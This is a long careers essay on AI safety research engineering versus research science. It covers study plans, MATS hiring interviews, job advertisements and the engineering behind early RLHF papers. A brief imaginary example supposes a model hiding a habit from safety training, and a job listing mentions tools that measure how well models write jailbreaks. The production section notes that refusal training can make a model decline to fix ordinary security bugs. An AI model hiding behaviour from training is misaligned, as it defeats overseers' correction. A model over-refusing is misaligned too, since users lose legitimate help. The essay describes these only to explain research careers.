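*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) is the most detailed plan for someone starting from nothing. Its author was helping to run a student group at Stanford and was not yet a research engineer. The guide divides preparation into seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk through programming, machine learning, deep learning and transformers to reproducing at least five papers and then doing original experiments. The author estimated 100 to 200 hours for each level and thought that people became employable at the sixth, when they could reproduce papers. Staff at seven organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood, had told the author that this skill both distinguished strong candidates and prepared them for the work.

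Estimates of the time needed differ widely, mainly because the advisers had different beginners in mind.

| Source | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, Olsson's guide | Strong software engineer who knows the basics of machine learning | At least 200 hours |
| Wiblin and Harris, Ziegler's case | Strong programmer with only basic machine learning | About six weeks full time |
| *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a reply by Jones | Good developer who knows the mathematics but no machine learning | A few months full time |
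| *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* | Beginner | 700 to 1,400 hours |

The levels on deep learning, transformers and reproducing papers cover roughly what Olsson meant by practice. They total 300 to 600 hours, which fits her minimum of 200. Jones added that people who did not already know calculus, linear algebra and probability faced a longer, less predictable path, because people differ more in how easily they learn mathematics than in how easily they learn machine learning.

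None of these figures includes the time it takes to learn software engineering. The second of the seven levels takes a beginner as far as an introductory university course in Python, with some practice in testing and documenting code. Olsson required people to be able to pass an interview at Google, and Jones would consider only people who were already great software engineers. Reaching that standard usually takes years. An Anthropic employee quoted by Rogers-Smith called a long history of writing code the hard part and machine learning the easy bit, which the company could teach. An experienced programmer could therefore move into safety within months. A student who has just learned Python can expect to spend several years in ordinary software jobs or internships first, which makes the engineer's head start over a PhD student much smaller than Ziegler's story suggests.

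The Stanford student warned that people who followed the seven levels alone had a high chance of failing for lack of support, and urged them to find a mentor and a few others to work with. Jones had planned to publish his post asking for great engineers alongside a second one on how to become good enough to pass his test. The second subject was much harder than he had expected, and he published the first post without it.

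## The case that experienced researchers are the real shortage

The Stanford student's warning about studying alone raises the question of who will mentor all these newcomers. Some people in the field think its main problem is that it has plenty of capable junior engineers and new PhDs but too few people with the experience to choose a team's direction and supervise others. Much of the evidence comes from MATS, the training programme, which has twice interviewed employers about whom they want to hire.

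### Two rounds of interviews

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people for between 30 minutes and two hours each. The group included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, and all of them spoke on condition of anonymity. The results appeared in MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues. ("yams" is a forum name, and this is Carson Jones, not Andy Jones of Anthropic.)

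The team first examined a claim they had often heard, that AI safety was short of research leadership above all else, and concluded that it was only partly right. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that needed more people to share the work of leading, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep insight. Smaller organisations had usually formed around a founder's vision and had plenty of ideas to work on.

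John Teichman carried out the second round for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. This time the main finding was a shortage of senior people. Teichman reported that many talented juniors were entering the field but that organisations could not absorb them, because a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people well.

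### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

Both studies sort people by their strengths instead of their job titles. Iterators, as yams and colleagues define them, are strong experimenters who work fast, learn from each result and know what to run next. Connectors link theories about the dangers of advanced AI to experiments that can be done now, and sometimes open up a new line of research. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or communicating. Their closest equivalent in the software industry is the technical programme manager, who coordinates engineers and has to understand their work.

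In the imaginary project on planted faults, a connector might come up with the idea that a model could hide a habit from safety training, and see how to test it. An iterator would see the first results and have the next comparison running by the afternoon. An amplifier would keep four such projects on schedule and notice when a researcher was stuck.

The types don't match the two jobs neatly. Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that an iterator is not an engineer who just carries out tasks. He described himself as an iterator during his physics PhD, when he tested new hypotheses within established theories. In the comments on the 2024 study, one of its authors called the research engineer a mostly iterator-like role with different technical requirements. So someone with either job title could be an iterator if they can decide what to try next.

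### What employers wanted in 2024

The 2024 study gives the top two needs for each kind of organisation.

| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at companies building the largest models | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small safety organisations (fewer than 10 full-time staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing safety organisations (10 to 30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
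| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a long backlog of experiments and most wanted experienced iterators who could get through it. They also set a very high bar for programming. Small organisations typically pursued one founder's ideas and could not afford dedicated managers. Their preference for iterators over machine-learning engineers is the most direct evidence in either study on the choice between research and engineering. An employer with six staff presumably wants each of them to plan experiments as well as program them. By about twenty staff, organisations badly needed amplifiers to manage people and projects.

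Few employers were looking for connectors, although many people who wanted to be connectors were applying to MATS. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Most organisations would still have hired a connector who was an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new ones.

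In 2024 employers felt a shortage of supervisors much more than a shortage of connectors, the people who set directions. Advisers who speak of a shortage of research leads tend not to distinguish the two, because a lead does both. But hiring demand is a poor measure of a connector's value, because a connector who founds an organisation creates jobs that no current employer would have advertised. A reader commented that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A co-author agreed that the study had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations.

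A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, objected that the study undervalued research engineers. The commenter wrote that the team saw managers as its most important vacancy, but that one of its recent papers would have been impossible without engineers who solved very hard problems. An author replied that a single manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. If the organisation could not otherwise have hired those people, crediting the manager with half their output makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees.

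### Why beginners can't get in

MATS found in 2025 that the shortage of supervisors makes employers "hyper-selective". They can't spend time training juniors, so they hire people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research lead has 20 hours a week for supervision. A beginner needs four of those hours and an experienced iterator needs two, and each completes one experiment a week. The lead can supervise five beginners, who complete five experiments a week, or ten experienced people, who complete ten. An employer may therefore leave a job open even when good beginners apply. A beginner hired today completes 52 experiments in a year. If the employer instead waits six months and uses the same four hours to supervise two experienced people, they also complete 52 by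 the end of the year, and from then on they complete twice as many as the beginner would. Once the lead's hours are full, another beginner adds no experiments, while a second lead adds five a week by supervising beginners or ten by supervising experienced people.

The example leaves out that beginners learn. After a year or two they may need no more help than an experienced hire, and some will supervise others. But they may do so for a different employer, so each organisation has a reason to let someone else train them. This is a good argument for donor-funded training programmes. In the same podcast, Kidd said that MATS picks the people it can turn into research leads fastest, even if others would gain more from the programme, because leads increase how many people the field can take in.

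Fast growth makes the problem worse. In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that some managers at the leading companies had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. If a team triples in a year and each manager has ten reports, more than a quarter of the original members must be managers by the end, unless the company hires managers from outside. Kidd said a fast-growing organisation must decide whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. He thinks this is why many people retrain to a moderate level and then find no job.

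Employers also want to hear from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. Interviewees for the 2025 study gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some thought three-month fellowships were too short to show whether a person could work well without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

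Internal headcount rules stopped some larger organisations from growing even though they had the capacity, so a lack of supervisors does not explain every shortage of positions.

### Research taste

The 2025 study called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It defined taste as the ability to find promising directions, plan projects of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. This is broader than Rogers-Smith's definition, which concerns whether a question is worth pursuing. Taste in this broader sense is closely linked to supervision, because a person who has it needs less of a supervisor's time and can eventually supervise others.

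Like Gleave, Kidd thinks people acquire taste mainly by testing many ideas. He said on Into AI Safety that he had read a lot about how to teach it but found no solid method. MATS follows the 2024 study's recommendation to admit mostly iterators, who can start contributing early and may develop taste along the way. Its fellows write a research plan that explains which danger their work addresses and how it would help. MATS uses the plan to decide who gets an extension. Connectors are harder to train because they need long conversations with experts, whose time is scarce.

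Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, relayed a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd thought this underrated iterators, since even applicants to one MATS mentor's group must come up with original hypotheses during a ten-hour test. Haimes replied that one or two MATS alumni he had worked with had strong technical skills but could not yet form hypotheses and analyse results as rigorously as he wanted. Kidd conceded that mentors differ in how well they teach this, and that the programme sometimes selects the wrong people.

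How much taste the field needs depends partly on whether its current ideas are good. Kidd reported that the connectors who run labs already have more ideas than their staff can test. He was sceptical of critics who dismiss all current approaches and call for radically new ones, because he doubted they would recognise a good idea. But those lab heads mostly work on their own ideas, so they are unlikely to think them worthless. If current approaches turn out to be inadequate, adding iterators will just produce more experiments on the wrong questions. Catherine Olsson made a similar point about engineers in 2018.

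### How far to trust the interviews

Neither study gives counts, and the 2025 study describes itself as a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". In 2025, a majority of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. But MATS doesn't say how many technical organisations there were, so the majority could be just over half or nearly all of them. Anonymity may have helped employers speak frankly, but it also stops outsiders from checking what they said.

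MATS trains the kind of people it reports a need for. Its advertisement for the summer 2026 programme calls AI safety one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. The 2024 study concluded that the programme should favour iterators, whom MATS finds comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. The 2025 study calls fellowships a crucial route into employment. The findings that are awkward for MATS, such as the complaint that three months is too short to judge a researcher, deserve more trust.

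Nobody has formally checked whether the 2024 findings held up. When a reader asked, Teichman replied that he had not expressly assessed this, but his impression was that the three types were still useful and the emphasis was shifting. He said companies still wanted iterators, and some now wanted people who combined the strengths of iterators and connectors, or iterators with extremely good taste. He suggested checking back in two years.

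The 2024 interviewees made conflicting predictions. Most people in the 2025 study expected connectors to gain, but a few months later Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers would probably be the most wanted type within a year or two. Kidd edited the first study and guided the second, so his interviews don't independently support them.

Kidd calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, but he also said that 275 people applied to mentor in one summer programme and that MATS rejected about 80 per cent of them. He estimated that at least 100 good mentors miss out, and he passes their names to other programmes. One explanation may be that people are willing to guide a fellow for a few months, but employers need someone to take responsibility for a junior all year round. Even so, the field seems to have more people able to mentor than "bottleneck" suggests.

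BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* partly supports this case. It reports that employers struggled most to find people who cared deeply about AI risk and could own and lead work independently. Such people might have years of professional experience or just a few impressive projects, so the finding is more about independence than research seniority. BlueDot also runs courses for newcomers, and the employers it surveyed included policy and communications organisations.

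Several leaders questioned for 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* were more encouraging. They said talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship to get hired. But they excluded technical research jobs, which fits the MATS finding that beginners in technical work face a high bar.

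The strongest evidence against the case is that employers still want iterators. The 2025 study found a strong preference for them in technical research, and Kidd said they were still what everyone most wanted to hire. In the 2024 comments, an author recalled that many interviewees asked for about fifty iterators, ten amplifiers and one or two connectors. These requests are compatible with a shortage of supervisors, since the ten amplifiers would manage the fifty iterators, but they don't support the stronger claim that the field mainly needs people to set new directions. The most plausible reading of the two studies is that employers want iterators who already have experience, and the field lacks the supervisors to train enough of them.

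### What this means for engineers and PhD students

For engineers, the shortage strengthens the case for first spending several years in an ordinary software job. A technology company pays senior staff to train juniors, so the engineer needs less help on moving to AI safety. Someone who has taught themselves machine learning in six months and never worked in a team is in a much worse position. The 2025 interviewees also expected AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

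An engineer who wants to lead must learn to choose research questions, and a good safety team is one place to learn. According to the 2024 study, iterators improve their research taste by running many experiments and following debates in the field, and with enough experience they often suit roles meant for connectors. A co-author added that many organisations promote managers from staff who have been there for more than a year. Kidd advised iterators to build management skills for the same reason.

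A PhD offers another way round the shortage, because most university supervisors work outside AI safety, so supervising students doesn't take their time away from the field. Another argument, from Gleave, is that a supervisor's regular judgments teach taste. Kidd thinks many people should stay in academia until they have a PhD, and says that MATS fellows with research experience do much better on average. A PhD is not a requirement, since about 15 per cent of fellows already have one and 20 per cent have not finished a bachelor's degree. A student whose supervisor is unknown in AI safety should also do a project with someone whom employers there trust, such as a fellowship mentor, because otherwise the reference letter may count for little.

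New PhDs are not automatically supervisors, so the shortage favours the degree only if it leads to that role. In the earlier example, a lead was worth 2 employees and the graduate overtook the engineer after 7.5 years. If a lead is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, the 2024 estimate for managers, this takes 5.6 to 6.7 years. If only half of graduates become leads, the average graduate needs 6.3 to 8.3 years under the 2024 estimate, compared with 10 if a lead is worth 2 employees.

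Under the same estimate, an engineer who becomes a manager can produce more in total than the student. Suppose the engineer is promoted after four years and then produces 2.5 units a year, as much as a graduate who leads. By the end of year five the engineer has produced 6 units and the student 2, and from then on they produce the same amount each year. The comparison therefore depends on how often engineers on safety teams become managers or research leads, and neither MATS study gives a figure for this.

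## Whether research and engineering are still separate jobs

Engineers who become research leads already blur the distinction between the two jobs. Some people in the field think the choice is a false one, because engineers and scientists now do much the same work. Andy Jones argued this in his 2021 recruitment post, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers, and that the line was disappearing at every industrial lab he knew as research came to depend on large amounts of custom software.

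Jones contrasted this with an older arrangement, in which researchers wrote quick prototypes and engineers turned them into finished versions. That works when the prototype is a short program on one machine. But when testing an idea requires a model spread over many chips, even the first trial is an engineering project, and a researcher who can't write the code has to wait for someone who can. Jones wrote that some of the purest engineers at Anthropic spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and trying out changes to the model's design. One of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call each other.

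Jones's own account keeps much of the distinction between the two jobs, though. He could still tell the pure engineers from the pure researchers, and he said the company was short of engineers specifically. He also worried that good engineers, put off by the older arrangement, were applying for research posts and doing badly because employers judged them on measures they were not best at. That can only happen if employers judge the two groups differently. Jones makes a good case that the daily work overlaps, but someone deciding what to study for the next five years also needs to know whom employers will hire.

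### Who did what on GPT-3

Jones's most striking example was that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were both engineers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), as the paper is titled, gives no job titles but lists what each of its 31 authors contributed. Brown and Mann were among the seven people who built the models and training infrastructure and the four who ran the main training experiments. Mann also helped collect and filter the training data. Daniel Ziegler, who had prepared for his engineering job in six weeks, was another of the seven.

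This fits what Jones said, except that the paper has four equal first authors, Brown, Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. All four became first authors largely by building things. Ryder did much the same work as Brown, and Subbiah helped program the tasks used to test the finished model.

Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training data) to guide decisions about the model. Dario Amodei "designed and led the research" and was also one of the seven people who built the models, so the research leader was writing code for the project. By contrast, six authors are credited only with making OpenAI's computing clusters run the largest models efficiently.

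First authorship in machine learning usually goes to whoever did most of the hands-on work, and much of that work on GPT-3 was engineering. The example therefore shows that engineers can earn the main credit for a landmark result, but not that they set its direction, which is what 80,000 Hours and Rogers-Smith mean by leading. GPT-3 was also not a safety project, and few safety teams have 31 people to divide the work among.

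### Blurred roles and shared titles

80,000 Hours says that the boundary between contributor and lead is "increasingly blurry" at some large labs, in explaining that a contributor can become a lead without a PhD. It names no labs and gives no examples, and this is a different boundary from Jones's. If 80,000 Hours is right, an engineer may gradually take over the direction of a project without ever applying for a lead's job. But in the same review, it still expects leads to program less than contributors.

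People who think the jobs have merged also point to the title "member of technical staff", which both OpenAI and Anthropic use. Sky News Arabia's *مسمى وظيفي "غامض" ينتشر في شركات الـ AI.. فماذا يعني؟* (roughly, "A 'vague' job title is spreading in AI companies. What does it mean?") reports that Stanford researchers Nick Bloom and Gideon Moore counted LinkedIn profiles with that title. In December 2025, 39 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 31 per cent of OpenAI's and 26 per cent of xAI's listed it as their current job.

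Bell Labs was using the title "member of technical staff" by the late 1920s, according to 一色 (Isshiki) in *なぜAI企業は社内で「ソフトウェアエンジニア」と呼ばなくなったのか* ("Why AI companies stopped saying 'software engineer' internally"). Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2023 that they chose it because they did not want to divide people into researchers and engineers. The computer scientist Alan Kay had told them that Xerox's research centre used the title, and they liked it.

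The title also makes it harder for rivals to identify staff to poach. A profile that reads "senior staff research engineer, pretraining" shows a person's specialty and rank, whereas "member of technical staff" reveals almost nothing. Isshiki concludes that these companies still have distinct duties and ranks, which the title merely hides. OpenAI, for example, tells applicants that researchers and engineers share the internal title, but it still advertises "senior staff" posts so that outsiders can see the level. Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, raises the same problem for personnel departments, which still have to settle pay and promotions. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is the most open about the role behind the title. It explains in *Member of Technical Staff (LLM Development)*, an advertisement for a post outside safety, that the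 new member will do a job equivalent to a research engineer's.

Job titles are therefore weak evidence either way. Advertisements are better, because an employer has to describe the person it wants.

### What employers advertise

DeepMind's alignment team advertised for scientists and engineers separately in 2022, and Google DeepMind still did so in 2026. The company requires engineers on AGI safety to have a degree and three years' experience, and prefers those who have also trained large models and worked on applied safety research.

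Google DeepMind has different requirements for scientists. Its *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness* role calls for a PhD and a strong publication record. Its *Research Scientist, Agentic Safety* role, which involves work on AI systems that act on their own, accepts equivalent practical experience in place of the PhD. So does its *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* role (2026), which is not a safety post. Applicants for that role must also have led a research agenda for two years.

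The two jobs' tasks are much more alike than their entry requirements. The multimodal scientist has to think of ideas and implement them rapidly. The agentic safety scientist debugs agents, builds prototypes good enough for production and works with product teams. For its *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* role, Google DeepMind wants someone at ease with both new research questions and the technical work of implementing ideas. The overlap is mostly in one direction, because Google DeepMind expects its safety scientists to program but doesn't require its safety engineers to have published.

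Anthropic comes closest to Jones's description. In April 2024 it advertised for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* and wanted people who would call themselves both a scientist and an engineer. By March 2026 the post had become *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, with much the same opening text. A January 2026 copy from Anthropic's site still described what applicants would do "as a Research Engineer". Anthropic seems to have opened an engineering job to scientists rather than created a new one.

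According to a July 2026 listing of the Anthropic post, applicants need strong software or machine-learning engineering skills, experience with empirical research, and Python. The new hire might build tools that measure how well a language model can write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around another model's safety training. Another possible project is AI debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth more easily. The new hire also contributes to papers and talks. The listing gives one salary range for both engineers and scientists.

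| Post | Background the employer asks for | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer or scientist, alignment | Strong engineering, empirical research experience, Python | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer, AGI safety (US) | Bachelor's degree or equivalent, three years' experience, work with research teams | $174,000 to $253,000, plus equity |
| Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) | PhD or equivalent, six years' experience, at least one publication | $262,000 to $365,000, plus equity |

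The scientist's post at Google DeepMind is far more senior than the engineer's, so its higher salary isn't evidence that scientists earn more than engineers. The bottom of Anthropic's range is higher than the top of Google DeepMind's range for engineers, so an engineer's choice of employer may matter more for pay than the choice between the two jobs. The figures leave out equity, which could be worth a great deal at either company.

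One of OpenAI's vacancies, *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, is a scientist's job with no counterpart in machine-learning engineering. It is for an experienced social scientist who will study how AI affects people, taking an ambiguous question through study design and data analysis to a recommendation. This is policy work, not technical safety work, but it shows what a scientist's job looks like when the person is responsible for the research question.

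Job advertisements are limited evidence because they describe whom a company says it wants, which may differ from whom it hires. Anthropic's advertisement for *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, for example, encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

### How employers test applicants

Hiring tests bring the two jobs closer together, because scientists have to show that they can program. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, wants scientists with published research for its *Research Scientist, Safety Post Training* job, but interviews them on building and debugging machine-learning prototypes as well as on research concepts. Anthropic conducts all interviews in Python for a post leading research on reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people will prefer.

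Employers test for different kinds of programming. Scale AI promises not to ask puzzles like those on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for interviews. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* says such puzzles are a poor match for the daily work but are unlikely to go away. It recommends practising until one can reliably solve medium-difficulty ones in about 30 minutes, after which more practice brings diminishing returns. Someone applying to several employers should probably prepare for both kinds of interview.

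### Research and production

Based on its 2025 interviews with employers, MATS describes two distinct roles at the companies building the most advanced models. Some people do safety research, exploring and testing new ideas, and others put those ideas into the systems that customers use. MATS found that this divide has little to do with who holds a PhD.

The production work is difficult in the way Shah described at Gemini, because one change has unpredictable effects elsewhere. For example, training a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks might also make it follow instructions less closely or refuse to fix an ordinary security bug. A research team can publish a method after showing that it works in an experiment, but a production team has to make it work alongside everything else.

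According to MATS, people can't study this work outside the leading companies, and it takes senior software skills that usually come from years in industry. The companies therefore fill these posts largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems, so it is hard for someone from an outside fellowship to get one. MATS found that outsiders had a better chance in safety research, particularly if they had a speciality such as evaluating language models or cared strongly about the company's mission.

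Anthropic advertises to outsiders for software engineers on its Safeguards team, who build systems that monitor its models and detect misuse. The job pays $320,000 to $425,000 and requires a bachelor's degree or comparable experience, five to ten or more years of software engineering, preferably on spam, fraud or abuse, and knowledge of Python and TypeScript, a language for web applications. These engineers also report patterns of abuse to the research teams, who use this information to make the next model harder to misuse.

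Some jobs combine research and production work. Anthropic's researcher on reward models has to lead a research agenda and ship improvements to production systems, and Google DeepMind's agentic safety scientist works with product teams. But for many software engineers, the divide between research and production probably matters more than the one between scientist and engineer, because long experience with large systems is more useful in production than in research.

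### What to learn first

Anyone aiming at either job in empirical safety needs to write Python, run experiments on language models and find out why they fail. In the imaginary project on planted faults, a scientist who couldn't read the grader's code might have published the false result, and an engineer who didn't understand the comparison model might not have seen that the error mattered.

Both also need some research habits, which are easy to learn. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* recommends looking for quick ways to rule out an idea before spending time and compute on it. Its author, a research lead, keeps a log detailed enough to make sense of a graph months later, and needs it for that about once a week. At small organisations, where "researcher" means a blend of the two jobs, a newcomer will need all of this from the start.

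This means that the first year or so of preparation need not depend on the choice. After that the paths separate, because some qualifications take years to get:

- For scientist posts at Google DeepMind and Scale AI, the main ones are publications, and at Google DeepMind usually a PhD or its equivalent. For senior posts, applicants may also need to have led a research agenda.
- For production work, they are years of professional software engineering in large shared codebases.
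- For a joint post like Anthropic's, a candidate needs real strength in engineering and some empirical research, and can get these in either order.

Engineers can keep a research career open by choosing a team that puts engineers' names on papers, and PhD students can keep engineering open by contributing to a large shared codebase, which they rarely do for a thesis. Employers told MATS that candidates often couldn't find their way around such code or judge whether a program needs to last for a week or for years. They suggested giving fellows a shared codebase and computing cluster to practise on.

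A few research jobs ask for no engineering background. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* is a four-month post for people with a PhD or equivalent research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows test how well Claude reasons in their field. However, applicants must already use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in their daily work.

For senior applicants, the route they took seems to matter less. Anthropic (2026) invites professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers to apply for the same paid residency of six weeks to six months, at the same rate of pay. None of them needs a background in machine learning. Anthropic wants people who have led ambitious technical work, and says that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most. Applicants must still pass a technical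 assessment before the research discussion, according to an October 2026 listing for the London post (Anthropic, 2026).

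## What the first human-feedback experiments demanded of engineers

OpenAI's safety team hired its first research engineer in 2018, and its experiments show why it needed one. Much of the team's work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned prediction of which outputs people prefer. Three papers published between 2017 and 2020 trace the method from simulated robots to language models. Daniel Ziegler, the engineer who had prepared for six weeks, co-wrote the last two.

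Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the program does. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or summarising an article well. But most people can say which of two attempts is better, and RLHF learns a reward function from those judgements.

### Three experiments

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. On the robot tasks, this nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari results were mixed: the program did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at a driving game, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it never got beyond the first level of Qbert.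 The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no scoring formula, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released that year. The team trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. The summaries, discussed below, were less successful.

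*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) focused on Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the writers' own in 61 per cent of comparisons. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but labellers still preferred its summaries about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length.

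| Paper | Task | Size of model | Human comparisons | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robot tasks, seven Atari games | Small networks (no parameter count given) | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | No statement |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing stories, summarising | 774 million parameters | 5,000 per style, up to 60,000 for summaries | Ziegler and Stiennon contributed equally |
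| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarising Reddit posts | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters | 64,832 | Joint team project, four authors in random order, Christiano as team lead |

None of the credits separates engineering from research, whereas the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions partly does. The 2017 paper gives one small clue about the labour behind it in its instructions to contractors, which told them to message "@tom" (presumably Tom Brown, a co-author) if the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes.

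By 2020 the safety team also depended on engineers outside it. Stiennon and colleagues thanked all four of the GPT-3 paper's first authors for training the models that the new work started from. They also thanked six other people by name, "and many others", for the computing infrastructure, and another person for writing fast routines for the graphics chips.

### Collecting the comparisons

The method has four parts: collecting comparisons, training a reward model to predict them, training the main model to score well with the reward model, and penalising it for drifting too far from where it started.

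Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. The program played and improved, people compared clips of its latest attempts, and the reward model trained on their answers. Collecting every comparison before training would have been simpler, but when the researchers tried it, the program behaved strangely. In the tennis-like game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played the same rally endlessly. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, and the reward model had learned only part of what makes play good.

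Ziegler and colleagues built a similar live system for language. It kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale AI, paused training whenever the answers fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. They complained that this system was much harder to build than separate programs would have been, and that a bug in any part broke the whole. Often they could find a bug only by switching off the live system and running one part alone. Scale AI also had trouble checking its workers fast enough, so it sometimes caught a worker giving bad answers only after those answers had gone into the reward model.

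The team decided to work in large batches in future, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. They built their own website for the labellers, whom they recruited through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies. New labellers went through paid training, and some comparisons came with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had preferred. Before seeing a post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities easy to miss after reading the post. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest workers.

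The work took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Each comparison took about two minutes or more, while the contractors who watched video clips in 2017 had needed three to five seconds. The result was good, as labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. A programmer had to build the website, but much of the improvement came from managing people well.

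### Turning comparisons into a reward

The reward model gives each option a score, r. All three papers turn scores into predictions in essentially the same way. For two options A and B:

P(a person prefers A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The gap between two scores predicts which clip or summary a person will prefer, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. A video clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment, and a summary gets a single score for the whole text.

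Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 0.69.

Training then compares the prediction with the person's answer. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. It is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the person chose A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the person chose B. Training moves the two scores a little further apart after an answer of A and closer together after an answer of B. The push is more than twice as strong for B (0.69 against 0.31) because the prediction was further off.

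The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 also give 0.69, and a trained reward model's scores can settle at any level. The next stage needs rewards on a steady scale, so whoever writes the code has to adjust them. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to an average of zero and a constant spread, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

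Labellers also make mistakes. If the model scores A ten points above B and a contractor presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10, which can outweigh dozens of sensible answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random. No answer can then have a predicted probability below 0.05, which limits the loss to about 3.0. In the example with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the adjustment changes the prediction only from 0.69 to 0.67.

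The reward model grew enormously in these three years. In 2017, the one for robots had two layers of 64 units, or some thousands of parameters. For text, the researchers copied a whole language model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The starting values of that layer and the order of the examples both affected the result, so Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) and kept the best. They also found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. This gave them a reason to use larger models, which are harder to run.

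### Training against the reward

In the next stage, the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler had practised on, adjusts the language model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues needed four networks for this: the model in training, the reward model, a value network that estimates how good a score to expect, and a frozen copy of the starting model for measuring drift. If each stores 6.7 billion parameters at four bytes apiece, the four take up about 107 gigabytes, not counting the working memory that training needs. No single graphics chip of the time had that much memory, so the work had to be spread over several. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics chip running for 320 days. Christiano and colleagues had trained an Atari player in about a day on one chip, for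 roughly $25.

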